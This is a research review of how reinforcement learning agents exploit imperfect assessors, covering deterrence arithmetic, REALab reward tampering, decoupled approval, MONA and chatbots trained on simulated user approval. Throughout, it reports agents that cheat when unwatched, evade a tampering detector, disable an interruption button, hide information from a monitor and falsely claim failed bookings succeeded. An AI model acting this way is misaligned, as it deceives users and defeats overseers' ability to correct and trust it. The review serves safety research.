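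They also calculate how inaccurate the verifier can be. Suppose the monitor scores +1 for a correct accusation, −1 for a false one and 0 for correctly reporting no deception. If the verifier's average score can be off by half a point, a false accusation may score as well as a correct report of no deception, and the monitor loses its reason to be accurate. Reversing the ruling on an accusation changes the score by two points, so the verifier must be wrong less than a quarter of the time to keep the average error below half a point. Li and colleagues compared six versions of the verifier on a search task where the agent had access to a forbidden source of answers. Two versions exceeded the error limit, and agents trained with them used the forbidden source almost every time. Agents trained with the other four used it in less than 0.5% of cases.

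### Random and systematic errors

In the inequality, s and f are fixed, which is reasonable if the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automatic checkers, shows that random errors multiply the training signal by s − f, in the notation used here. With s − f at 0.85, the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, and a policy can learn to produce that property. Suppose coverage is complete and the penalty is 3. If the assessor misses 10% of exploits at random, an exploit earns 0.3 on average and honest work earns 0.85. Now suppose the assessor catches every exploit except those hidden in a configuration file, which at first make up 10% of all exploits. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but exploits in a configuration file always earn 3 and all others earn 0. Training shifts the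 policy towards configuration files, so sensitivity falls towards zero although the assessor hasn't changed. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the assessor never applies it to these exploits.

Sensitivity measured before training is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity afterwards, unless the errors are random. For a similar reason, Wong and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour.

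Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by training models on arithmetic with faulty checkers. When a checker systematically rejected some correct answers, the effect was similar to that of random noise. When it systematically accepted some wrong answers, the results ranged from a plateau below the best achievable performance to complete collapse. An accepted wrong answer, which these studies call a false positive, corresponds to an exploit that a veto misses. A likely reason the effects differ is that a policy can respond to wrongful rejections by finding other correct answers that the checker accepts, whereas it can exploit a wrong answer that always passes.

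Real checkers tend to make systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a deployed set of programming tests and finds errors that persist in particular tasks. Earlier studies found that training tolerates checker error, but they mostly modelled the error as random, so their results may not carry over to such tests.

### When the policy can tell that someone is watching

The assumption most likely to fail is that the policy can't tell watched cases from unwatched ones. If it can, an exploit in an unwatched case earns 3 whatever the penalty. With 10% coverage and a penalty of 24, a policy that cheats only in unwatched cases averages about 2.7. The veto still appears to work if we compare only a policy that is always honest, which averages 0.88, with one that always cheats, which averages 0.84.

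A policy can exploit uneven coverage even if it can only roughly guess which cases the assessor will check. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and the assessor checks 18% of the short ones and 2% of the long ones. Average coverage is 10%, but deterring exploits on long tasks takes a penalty of about 118. A penalty of 24 deters them only on short tasks. Deterrence therefore depends on the lowest coverage in any group of cases that the policy can recognise. Coverage can vary simply because reviewers prefer short transcripts, or because a monitor reads the final answer but skips the output of tools.

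How the trainer handles unwatched cases also matters. If they still earn the ordinary task reward, training directly reinforces cheating on them. If the trainer discards them, training neither rewards nor corrects cheating there, and the policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises from the watched cases. The absent supervisor, a simulated grid environment, tests whether simple agents learn to behave differently when nobody is watching.

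### Judging from partial evidence

An assessor who looks at every answer may still see only part of what the system did to produce it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse how this affects training on human feedback. In their model, a reviewer sees an observation of the agent's behaviour, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. She then judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her on average, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, while the developer wants it to maximise the true average value J. The difference between them is

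J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

where overestimation is the amount by which the reviewer rates behaviour too highly, and underestimation the amount by which she rates it too low.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better and the reviewer overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent reduces the reviewer's underestimation but does worse at the task. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observation, they prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best. The best-looking policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so J_obs minus J is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

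In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent may try to install graphics software, and a reviewer reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. A log with no message about the software could mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. If the reviewer thinks such a log conceals a failure with probability q, she values it at −5q. Hiding a failure then looks better to her than showing it whenever q is below 80%, although it is actually worse. When they trained agents on feedback from a simulated reviewer, the agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

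Suspicion can cause the opposite failure. In another example, the agent installs a programming library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. A reviewer who distrusts a log with no message teaches the agent to print a long one that she would rather not read. An assessor who vetoed every log with no message would catch the hidden failures, which would raise s, but she would also flag honest work, which would raise f.

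Knowing what the reviewer believes helps the trainer, who can then treat her rating as a judgement of what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples. The standard method never found the best action, while the method that accounted for her beliefs found it in three versions, though they consider one of those successes lucky. In the fourth, several different sets of values would have produced the same ratings. A successful graphics installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched on error hiding, so the trainer can't tell from the ratings how much the reviewer would mind the hiding.

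In the model, the reviewer's observations depend only on the state of the environment. This helps her in one respect, because an agent can't mislead her by describing its own work.

Lang and Forré (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball, rather than forming probabilities over every possible sequence of events. If a reviewer approves of a hovering hand because she believes it has grasped the ball, the trainer should credit grasping and not hovering. This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she assumes that all neat code is correct, her ratings reveal how much she values neatness and correctness together but not how much she values each. To separate the two, she would need to rate some neat code that she knows is wrong.

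Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré propose taking candidates from the internal representations of large pretrained models. A rich enough set could replace the reviewer's features if a linear translation between the two exists. They report no experiments testing the proposal. It also requires a way to tell when the hand is actually holding the ball, which the reviewer misjudged.

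### Whether rewards for outward behaviour favour evasion

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that imperfect detection also shapes the goals a system learns. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and their results, as almost all rewards in current use do. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying, and the two can't be separated. Because some violations always go unnoticed, the reward reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" more consistently than "follow the rules". Byrnes expects a capable system to learn the rule with the exception, and to generalise from small violations to secretly looking for ways to escape control.

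One possible remedy is a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave that leads to a penalty. Byrnes thinks honeypots are useful as a check but won't change what the system wants, because a system that falls for one learns only that that opportunity was fake. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times for trying to escape, but would still leave if the guards disappeared and the gate stood open.

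His argument is mainly about future systems that plan ahead and get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's training on human feedback is too weak and too short-term to produce this result, but he is less sure about training on automatically checked tasks, where models have already learned to lie and cheat.

Commenters on the essay objected that each reward covers only a limited period, so a scheme that succeeds after that period brings no reward. Byrnes replies that people make plans spanning decades without having experienced rewards on that scale. Commenters also argued that AI assistants that help with monitoring don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the trained system can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes revised his essay in response and granted that such assistants might keep a comparably powerful system from drifting too far towards scheming,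 but he maintains that it would still want to avoid getting caught. He partly agrees with a third objection, that a reward based on the system's internal states has the same weakness because the system could learn to fake those states.

The deterrence inequality suggests another reply to Byrnes's argument. If misses are random and the penalty is large enough, a policy can't use the rule "cheat when you can get away with it", because it can't tell in advance when the assessor will miss an exploit. Its exploits then earn less on average than honest work, even counting the ones that succeed. Byrnes's argument therefore holds only if the policy can predict some misses. But a capable planner would look for predictable misses, and a developer can't easily show that none exist.

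Even perfect deterrence would not reveal the system's motives, because a policy that values the rules and one that has never found a safe opportunity to break them behave identically in training. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several motives compatible with highly rewarded behaviour, including the pursuit of reward itself, a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

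There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Both copies faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

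This fits part of Byrnes's claim, since the late version acted on its beliefs about the grader much more than the early one did. However, the late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the contrast mostly shows that the model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The experiment also doesn't test what the model does when it believes there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that its behaviour could then depart from what the developers want, because the approval it had been tracking no longer exists.

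### Audits, changing verifiers and multiple assessors

Unpredictable audits directly address the problem of a system recognising which tasks will be assessed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an openly speculative essay without experiments, proposes a light check on every task and a more intensive audit of a random few. The audits should include tasks where the light check found nothing and the system, when asked afterwards, admitted nothing. Otherwise the system and the checker could come to overlook the same problems, and nobody would examine them.

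For this purpose, an audit is random only if its selection doesn't depend on anything the policy does and the policy gets no advance sign of it. Planted test tasks can fail this condition because, according to the essay, a model may learn to recognise them and behave well only there. The audit must also be able to find what the less thorough check missed.

The fewer answers the assessor audits, the higher the penalty must be. In the running example, auditing 1% of answers requires a penalty of about 235. In a run the size of those by Wong and colleagues, with 102,400 responses, 1% is 1,024 audits, or about 170 hours of work at ten minutes each. If one response in a thousand contains a new kind of exploit, the auditors would see it about once on average, and there is a 36% chance that they would never see it. Auditors find more exploits per hour if they check suspicious answers more often,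 but a policy can then learn to avoid looking suspicious, so some audits must stay random.

Changing the verifier during training is meant to address systematic errors. The essay suggests giving the verifier an archive of past exploits to use in designing new tests. The policy keeps only the habits from its earlier training, so over time it would need exploits that no earlier version had tried. This assumes that new exploits resemble old ones closely enough for the archive to help.

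Li and colleagues tested a changing monitor, though without an archive. They kept the verifier fixed and retrained the monitor alongside the agent, rewarding it for accusations that the verifier confirmed. In the search task with the forbidden source of answers, an agent built on the language model Qwen3-4B used that source 97.3% of the time when the monitor stayed fixed and 0.0% when it kept learning. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24.8% and 0.0%. A monitor with 3 billion parameters also reduced unauthorised use to 0.0% when the agent had 8 billion.

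These results are strong, but they come from small models in a setting that suits the monitor. The monitor had access to everything the agent did, and each accusation had to quote evidence that a program could check against the record. Retraining also requires running and training another model, and it makes the method rely more on the fixed verifier. When Li and colleagues removed the program that checked the quotations, the verifier upheld about half of the monitor's bad claims, and unauthorised use rose to nearly 100%.

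A changing verifier can also become too strict. The essay describes a policy that fills its code with needless checks to satisfy an increasingly adversarial verifier, or that can no longer win because the verifier has drifted to a strange interpretation of the task. It proposes letting the policy appeal with specific evidence. To limit the effect of persuasion, one judge first decides without seeing the argument, and a higher judge compares that decision with one made after reading the argument.

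A simpler kind of appeal already exists for mathematics, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of their format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers. This lowers f, but it also lowers s if the model accepts too many wrong answers.

Several assessors can catch exploits that one of them always misses, depending on how the developer combines their verdicts. The table assumes three assessors, each with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It also assumes that their errors are independent, except on exploits that one or two of them always miss.

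| Arrangement | Checks per answer | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Sensitivity to an exploit one always misses | Sensitivity to an exploit two always miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can veto | 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% | 99% | 90% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% | 0% |
| One chosen at random | 1 | 90% | 5% | 60% | 30% |

When any of the three assessors can veto, s − f is about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a single assessor, so tripling the number of assessments barely helps against random errors. However, an exploit succeeds only if all three miss it. A majority vote reduces random error much more, but an exploit that two assessors always miss gets through every time. Choosing one assessor at random takes only one assessment per answer and gives every exploit in the table some chance of being detected. A larger penalty can make up for the lower sensitivity, as long as the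 policy can't tell which assessor it will get. For an exploit that two of the three always miss, the penalty needed is about 8.

Language models trained on similar data may well share blind spots, so adding more of them as assessors could provide little new information. An assessor with access to different evidence could help more. The essay suggests having the system itself confess, with a reward separate from the task's, and estimate whether the verifier noticed the exploit. That estimate would show developers where the verifier is weak. But training a system to predict what its verifier misses also gives it knowledge it could use to cheat, even if the reward for confessing never directly reinforces its behaviour on the task.

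## Experiments with agents in simulated worlds

A policy can exploit its assessor only if it discovers a way during training, and theory alone doesn't show how often that happens. Researchers can measure it in simulated worlds, because they define the true reward and can compare it with the reward the agent received.

Most simulators are unsuitable for studying this kind of manipulation because they send the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a platform without such a channel.

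### A reward made of blocks

In REALab, the agent controls a character in a three-dimensional world with ordinary simulated physics and receives all its feedback through objects in that world. The main device is a pair of blocks. To report a reward, the simulator moves one block, and the agent reads the reward as the distance between the two along one axis. If the agent pushes the movable block, it corrupts only one reading, because the simulator repositions that block for the next report. If it pushes the other block, the base, all later readings are wrong by the same amount, because the simulator still positions the movable block relative to where the base used to be. Kumar and colleagues intend the first case to represent a single distorted report from a user and the second to represent a lasting change in the user's preferences.

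In the main task, the character collects small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points, and taking it ends the episode. The best strategy is therefore to collect the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on this task and counted an episode as tampering if the reported and observed values ever differed by more than 10. This measure includes accidents, so a baseline agent that received its reward through a secure channel, and gained nothing by moving the blocks, was still counted as tampering in 6% of episodes. It earned an average true return (the total reward over an episode) of 14.8. An agent that learned from the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and earned 1.0. It went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

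The 78% figure depends on the design of the world. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far away. The result therefore shows what ordinary training does once it finds a way to tamper, but it is weak evidence of how often training would find one elsewhere. An agent in REALab can complete its task without ever noticing the blocks, whereas a personal assistant can hardly do its job without influencing the user who rates it. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the platform as an incomplete test, in which a method's failure should worry developers but its success does not guarantee that it will work in the real world.

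### Training against a tampering detector

An obvious response is to detect tampering and veto it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled episodes from agents that tampered and agents with a secure reward. When an agent was then trained with this detector, its reward was reduced in proportion to the detector's estimate of the probability that it was tampering. If that estimate exceeded 50%, the episode ended, so that the agent couldn't offset the penalty by tampering further.

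In advance tests, the detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had learned to tamper without it. When the researchers then used the detector in training the agent with the secure reward, accidental disturbances fell from 6% to 2% of episodes, and the agent still earned 14.4.

They then trained an agent on the blocks with the detector in place. This agent took longer to settle on tampering, but it eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without triggering a termination. It still moved the blocks, but differently from the agents whose behaviour the detector had learned to recognise.

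These figures imply that the detector caught tampering in 38% of all episodes, while tampering occurred in 84%, so its sensitivity had fallen from 100% to about 45% even though the detector itself hadn't changed. The difference between 84% and 78% is less informative, because tampering rates for agents trained on ordinary reward varied by 20% between training runs. The experiment shows that the detector failed to reduce tampering, but not that it made tampering more frequent.

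The large return from tampering helps to explain the failure. The returns observed by agents that tampered were roughly 300 times larger than those of the agent with the secure reward. If successful tampering yields 300 times the return of doing the task as intended and a caught attempt yields nothing, tampering has the higher expected return until the detector catches more than 99.7% of attempts. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but only if it increased with what the agent could gain by moving the blocks further.

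The detector would still have been useful for deciding whether to deploy the agent, since it kept ending many episodes. Uesato and colleagues worry more about a detector that catches tampering early in training and then stops finding any. The developers might conclude that the agent had stopped tampering when it had only learned to avoid detection.

### Decoupled approval

The detector tries to recognise tampering. Decoupled approval instead aims to make tampering useless, even if the supervisor never notices it. At each step, training proceeds as follows:

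1. The policy draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. One is an action to take and the other is a query, an action to ask about.
2. The agent takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. The supervisor rates the query, judging how good it would have been in the original situation, including its long-term consequences. The agent receives this rating, possibly in corrupted form.
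4. The trainer uses the rating to make the queried action more or less likely. The action that the agent took receives no credit or blame unless it happened to be the query as well.

Ordinary approval training omits the second draw and asks for a rating of the action the agent took, so an action that inflates the rating gets credit for the inflated rating. Under decoupling, the credit goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about.

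Suppose an agent has two actions, as in a miniature environment that Uesato and colleagues use. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The policy initially chooses each action half the time. Under ordinary approval, the good action receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training favours tampering. Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks the supervisor to rate, which adds 5 on average to both ratings. The good action then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, the same difference of 1 as if tampering had no effect on ratings.

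The general proof is short. Write k for the query, π(k) for its probability, δ(k) for the supervisor's true approval and c for the amount that corruption adds. The policy-gradient update then has the average value

average of [ (δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k) ]

= average of [ δ(k) · ∇log π(k) ] + average of [ c · ∇log π(k) ]

Because c depends on the action taken and not on the query, and the two draws are independent, the second term splits into a product:

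average of c × average of ∇log π(k)

The last factor is always zero:

Σ π(k) · ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities add up to 1 however the parameters change. Only the first term remains, and it is the update that uncorrupted approval would give. However large c is, it doesn't change the average direction of learning, although it does make individual updates noisier.

The proof requires the corruption to raise or lower all ratings by the same amount. An action that puts a reviewer in a good mood might do this. An action that persuades her that this kind of action is good doesn't, because it raises the rating only when the query is about the same kind of action. (If corruption can take any form at all, no method can learn.)

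Suppose that in the miniature example, tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the policy tampers with probability p. A query about tampering then receives 10p on average, and one about the good action receives 1. Training therefore favours the good action when p is below 10% and tampering when p is above 10%. Decoupling can still work if this kind of tampering is rare from the start. Uesato and colleagues also suspect this but have not proved it in general.

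Independence can also fail less visibly, as it did when Uesato and colleagues applied decoupling to Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The action taken and the action asked about are drawn independently at each step, but they are correlated over the whole of training. While a policy favours tampering, it tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so queries about tampering coincide with inflated ratings more often than other queries do. This biases the running estimates. The correction is to give more weight to updates for actions that the policy rarely asks about. In the miniature environment, the corrected method preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval.

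### How much decoupling helped in REALab

The table shows the results for the apple task. The agents with ordinary reward and the one with a secure reward all use Q-learning.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
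| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The return hardly changed. The supervisor didn't know about tampering or try to discourage it, so the improvement can't have come from better detection.

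Among the agents that used Q-learning, most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing reward with approval, which lowered it from 78% to 26%. Decoupling lowered it further to 12%. The approval agents maximise only the rating of the current action, so they have no reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks. They collected apples as intended and tampered when their route happened to take them past a block.

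In a second task, where agents had to collect some objects and avoid others, the supervisor did disapprove of tampering. Agents trained with ordinary approval and policy gradients tampered in only 1% of episodes, the same as with decoupled approval, and earned slightly more. Decoupling is therefore most useful against tampering that the supervisor doesn't recognise.

These results average only two training runs per method, although the runs differed by less than 3% in tampering for every method except ordinary reward. A network that had already learned the task from the true reward simulated the approval by rating the queries, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. A human supervisor would make mistakes, and decoupling would make her job harder because she would have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent didn't take. REALab also probably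 breaks the proof's assumption that corruption affects all queries equally, so the low tampering rates are encouraging, but the proof can't fully explain them.

### Agents that can see whether anyone is watching

In REALab, the supervisor is always available, and the agent can only interfere with the feedback. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested what agents do when the supervisor is sometimes absent. Their agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. A short path crosses a punishment tile, and a longer one goes around it. At the start of each episode, a coin toss decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and none if she is absent. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time.

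*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment and gives the payoffs. The long path always earns 41. The shortcut earns 47 when no supervisor is present, but its true value is 17 because the designers count the penalty even then.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. An agent that does this averages 44 in observed reward and 29 in true value. Anyone who examined only the supervised episodes would see a perfect score of 41 in each.

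If the agent couldn't see the supervisor, it would earn 47 − 30c on average by taking the shortcut, where c is the chance that she is present. It would earn more on the long path whenever c exceeded 20%. The actual chance was 50%, so supervision was frequent enough to discourage the shortcut and failed only because the agent could see when she was there. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest randomised inspections. They also suggest penalising any statistical connection between the agent's behaviour and the supervisor's presence.

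Leike and colleagues point out that the agents' failure isn't surprising, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding it. The agents still received the ordinary reward in unwatched episodes, and that reward favoured the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do if the trainer discarded those episodes. Leike and colleagues discuss learning a reward model from the supervisor's judgements as one remedy. The model could stand in for her while she is away if it remained accurate in situations she hadn't seen.

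### Agents whose actions someone overrides

If an assessor blocks or replaces an agent's actions, the agent may learn to avoid being overridden. In another of the gridworlds, the shortest route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. The agent trained with A2C learned to press the button, while the one trained with Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions.

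Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted this difference. On-policy algorithms such as A2C evaluate actions by what happens under the agent's actual behaviour, including interruptions. They therefore assign a lower value to a route on which someone often stops the agent, and the agent learns to avoid the route or disable the interruption. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning estimate what would happen if the agent could always continue with its best action. If someone makes the agent go up when it would have gone left, Q-learning updates its estimate for going up but not for going left.

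This indifference depends on how the trainer records the override. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow to learn from the action that took place rather than the one it had proposed. If the trainer had attributed the consequences of stopping to the proposed action, the agent could have learned that proposing that action kept it from reaching the goal.

Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt later studied overridden actions more generally. They found that some common algorithms ignore the overrides, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce their reward.

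The best response depends on the purpose of the override. When a technician stops a robot for maintenance, she doesn't want the robot to learn anything from it, so indifference is ideal. When an assessor blocks a harmful action, an indifferent agent may keep proposing it, and the assessor must keep blocking it. Penalizing the agent for the blocked proposal would discourage it from proposing the action again, but would also give it a reason to avoid the assessor. The policy-gradient methods common in language-model training are on-policy, so they are among the methods that Orseau and Armstrong expect to respond to interruptions unless the developer modifies them.

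### Foresighted approval with a short horizon

The approval agents in REALab tampered when they came across a block but didn't go looking for one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this property into a training method for agents that carry out long tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the expected rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

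ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer looks ahead and approves actions that seem useful for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. The agent gains nothing from an action that only sets up a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an agent would block a camera that can end its episode. In their gridworld, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole and earn a second point, enough to offset the penalty for 100 extra steps. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so it benefits only an agent whose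 training credits actions for later rewards.

The researchers varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead that training covered. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. The approval in this test came from the values of a policy that behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with considerable noise, it could succeed at some horizon without blocking the camera.

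The MONA paper also tested language models on two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step, and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected training on the first. In one task, a model wrote test cases and then code to pass them, while an automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivially easy, and code that passed them but failed better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code.

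In the other task, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor read the entire summary and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the summary became more or less favourable, and the decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

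The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the first model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is better evidence that a monitor can check every word of a text and still fail to detect what the text conveys.

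#### Where MONA fails

MONA depends on approval that doesn't use the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the quality of that decision as approval. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen copy, so the hidden use of nationality returned. Overseers can often judge an action most easily by waiting to see how it turns out, but doing so restores the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

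MONA also does not prevent one-step tricks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a reviewer think that an action will turn out well. It can therefore still gain reward by flattering the reviewer in a single answer or writing code that simply contains the expected test outputs. The approval agents in REALab had the same weakness. Decoupling reduced it by removing the reward for immediate tampering, whereas MONA's short horizon removes the reason to prepare future tampering.

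An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy that is excellent but looks bad to the overseer, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. A developer must also choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and for a very capable agent even one step could be too consequential. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered more monitoring sufficient.

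### When most assessors share a bias

Decoupling and MONA both assume that the approval is worth optimising. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from several assessors, most of whom are wrong in the same direction. (Their "decoupling" means that the agent's learned goal separates from the true one, and has nothing to do with decoupled approval.) They write each assessor's rating as

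rating = true reward + bias + random noise

Some assessors in the model are sycophantic and reward whatever the agent is already inclined to do, while others are lazy and reward shortcuts.

Suppose eight of ten assessors rate a flattering answer at 1 and a correct but unwelcome one at 0.5, while the other two give the true values of 0.2 and 1. The flattering answer averages 0.84 and the correct one 0.6. An agent that learns well from the average rating will come to choose the flattering answer, losing 0.8 points of true reward each time. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that whenever the action with the highest average rating isn't truly the best, any algorithm that successfully maximises the average rating accumulates a true loss that grows in proportion to the length of training. More ratings from the same assessors only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. Methods that estimate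 each assessor's reliability from agreement with the others do no better, because they treat the honest minority as unreliable.

Their remedy is to audit the assessors. From time to time, the agent checks an answer against something it can verify independently, such as a fact or a firm safety rule. It then reduces each assessor's weight according to how far her rating was from the result:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × error)

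where η determines how severely an error counts, and the agent rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the example, the eight biased assessors start with four times the combined weight of the two honest ones. Their ratings are off by at least 0.5 on every answer. With η at 1, ten checks reduce their combined weight to less than 3% of the honest pair's, and the correct answer then gets the higher rating. Ghasemi and Crowley report that in simulations their method found the best policy when a majority of assessors colluded, while methods based on consensus failed. They also claim that it works when 80% of assessors are adversarial.

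The proof assumes that the honest assessors agree with the checks more closely, on average, than the biased ones do. This is plausible if the bias shows up in things the agent can check, but a reviewer who rates factual answers accurately and overrates confident advice on matters nobody can verify would keep her full weight. Random error in the checks may also let some bias survive. Ghasemi and Crowley show that if the typical error of a check is σ, an assessor loses influence if its bias stays above 2σ, but a smaller bias may not be penalized. The method can work against a dishonest majority only because it has a source of truth outside the group, so the agent must not be able to influence that source either.

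## Language models trained on user approval with a judge that can veto

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a chatbot's users may share a bias. A developer who trains a chatbot on user approval could let an outside judge overrule that approval. Williams and colleagues ran the most direct published test of this arrangement, training a chatbot on the approval of simulated users while a separate language model vetoed harmful conversations.

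### How the training worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Another copy of the same model played the user, except in one environment where its ratings were too unrealistic and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave them instead. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot holds a conversation of one or two turns from each of 160 opening situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 of these in total, and no run used the same one twice.
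2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the user model gives each one.
3. The ten best conversations become positive examples and the ten worst become negative ones, as a substitute for thumbs up and thumbs down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that works with separate good and bad examples, makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

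Williams and colleagues repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising. The table shows what the chatbot learned in each environment when nobody could veto.

| Environment | The user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Has a problem such as addiction or anger and wants approval for giving in to it | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | Wants to book a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails and only the chatbot sees the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on without mentioning the error |
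| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political-questions | Asks for an opinion in words that hint at their own | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

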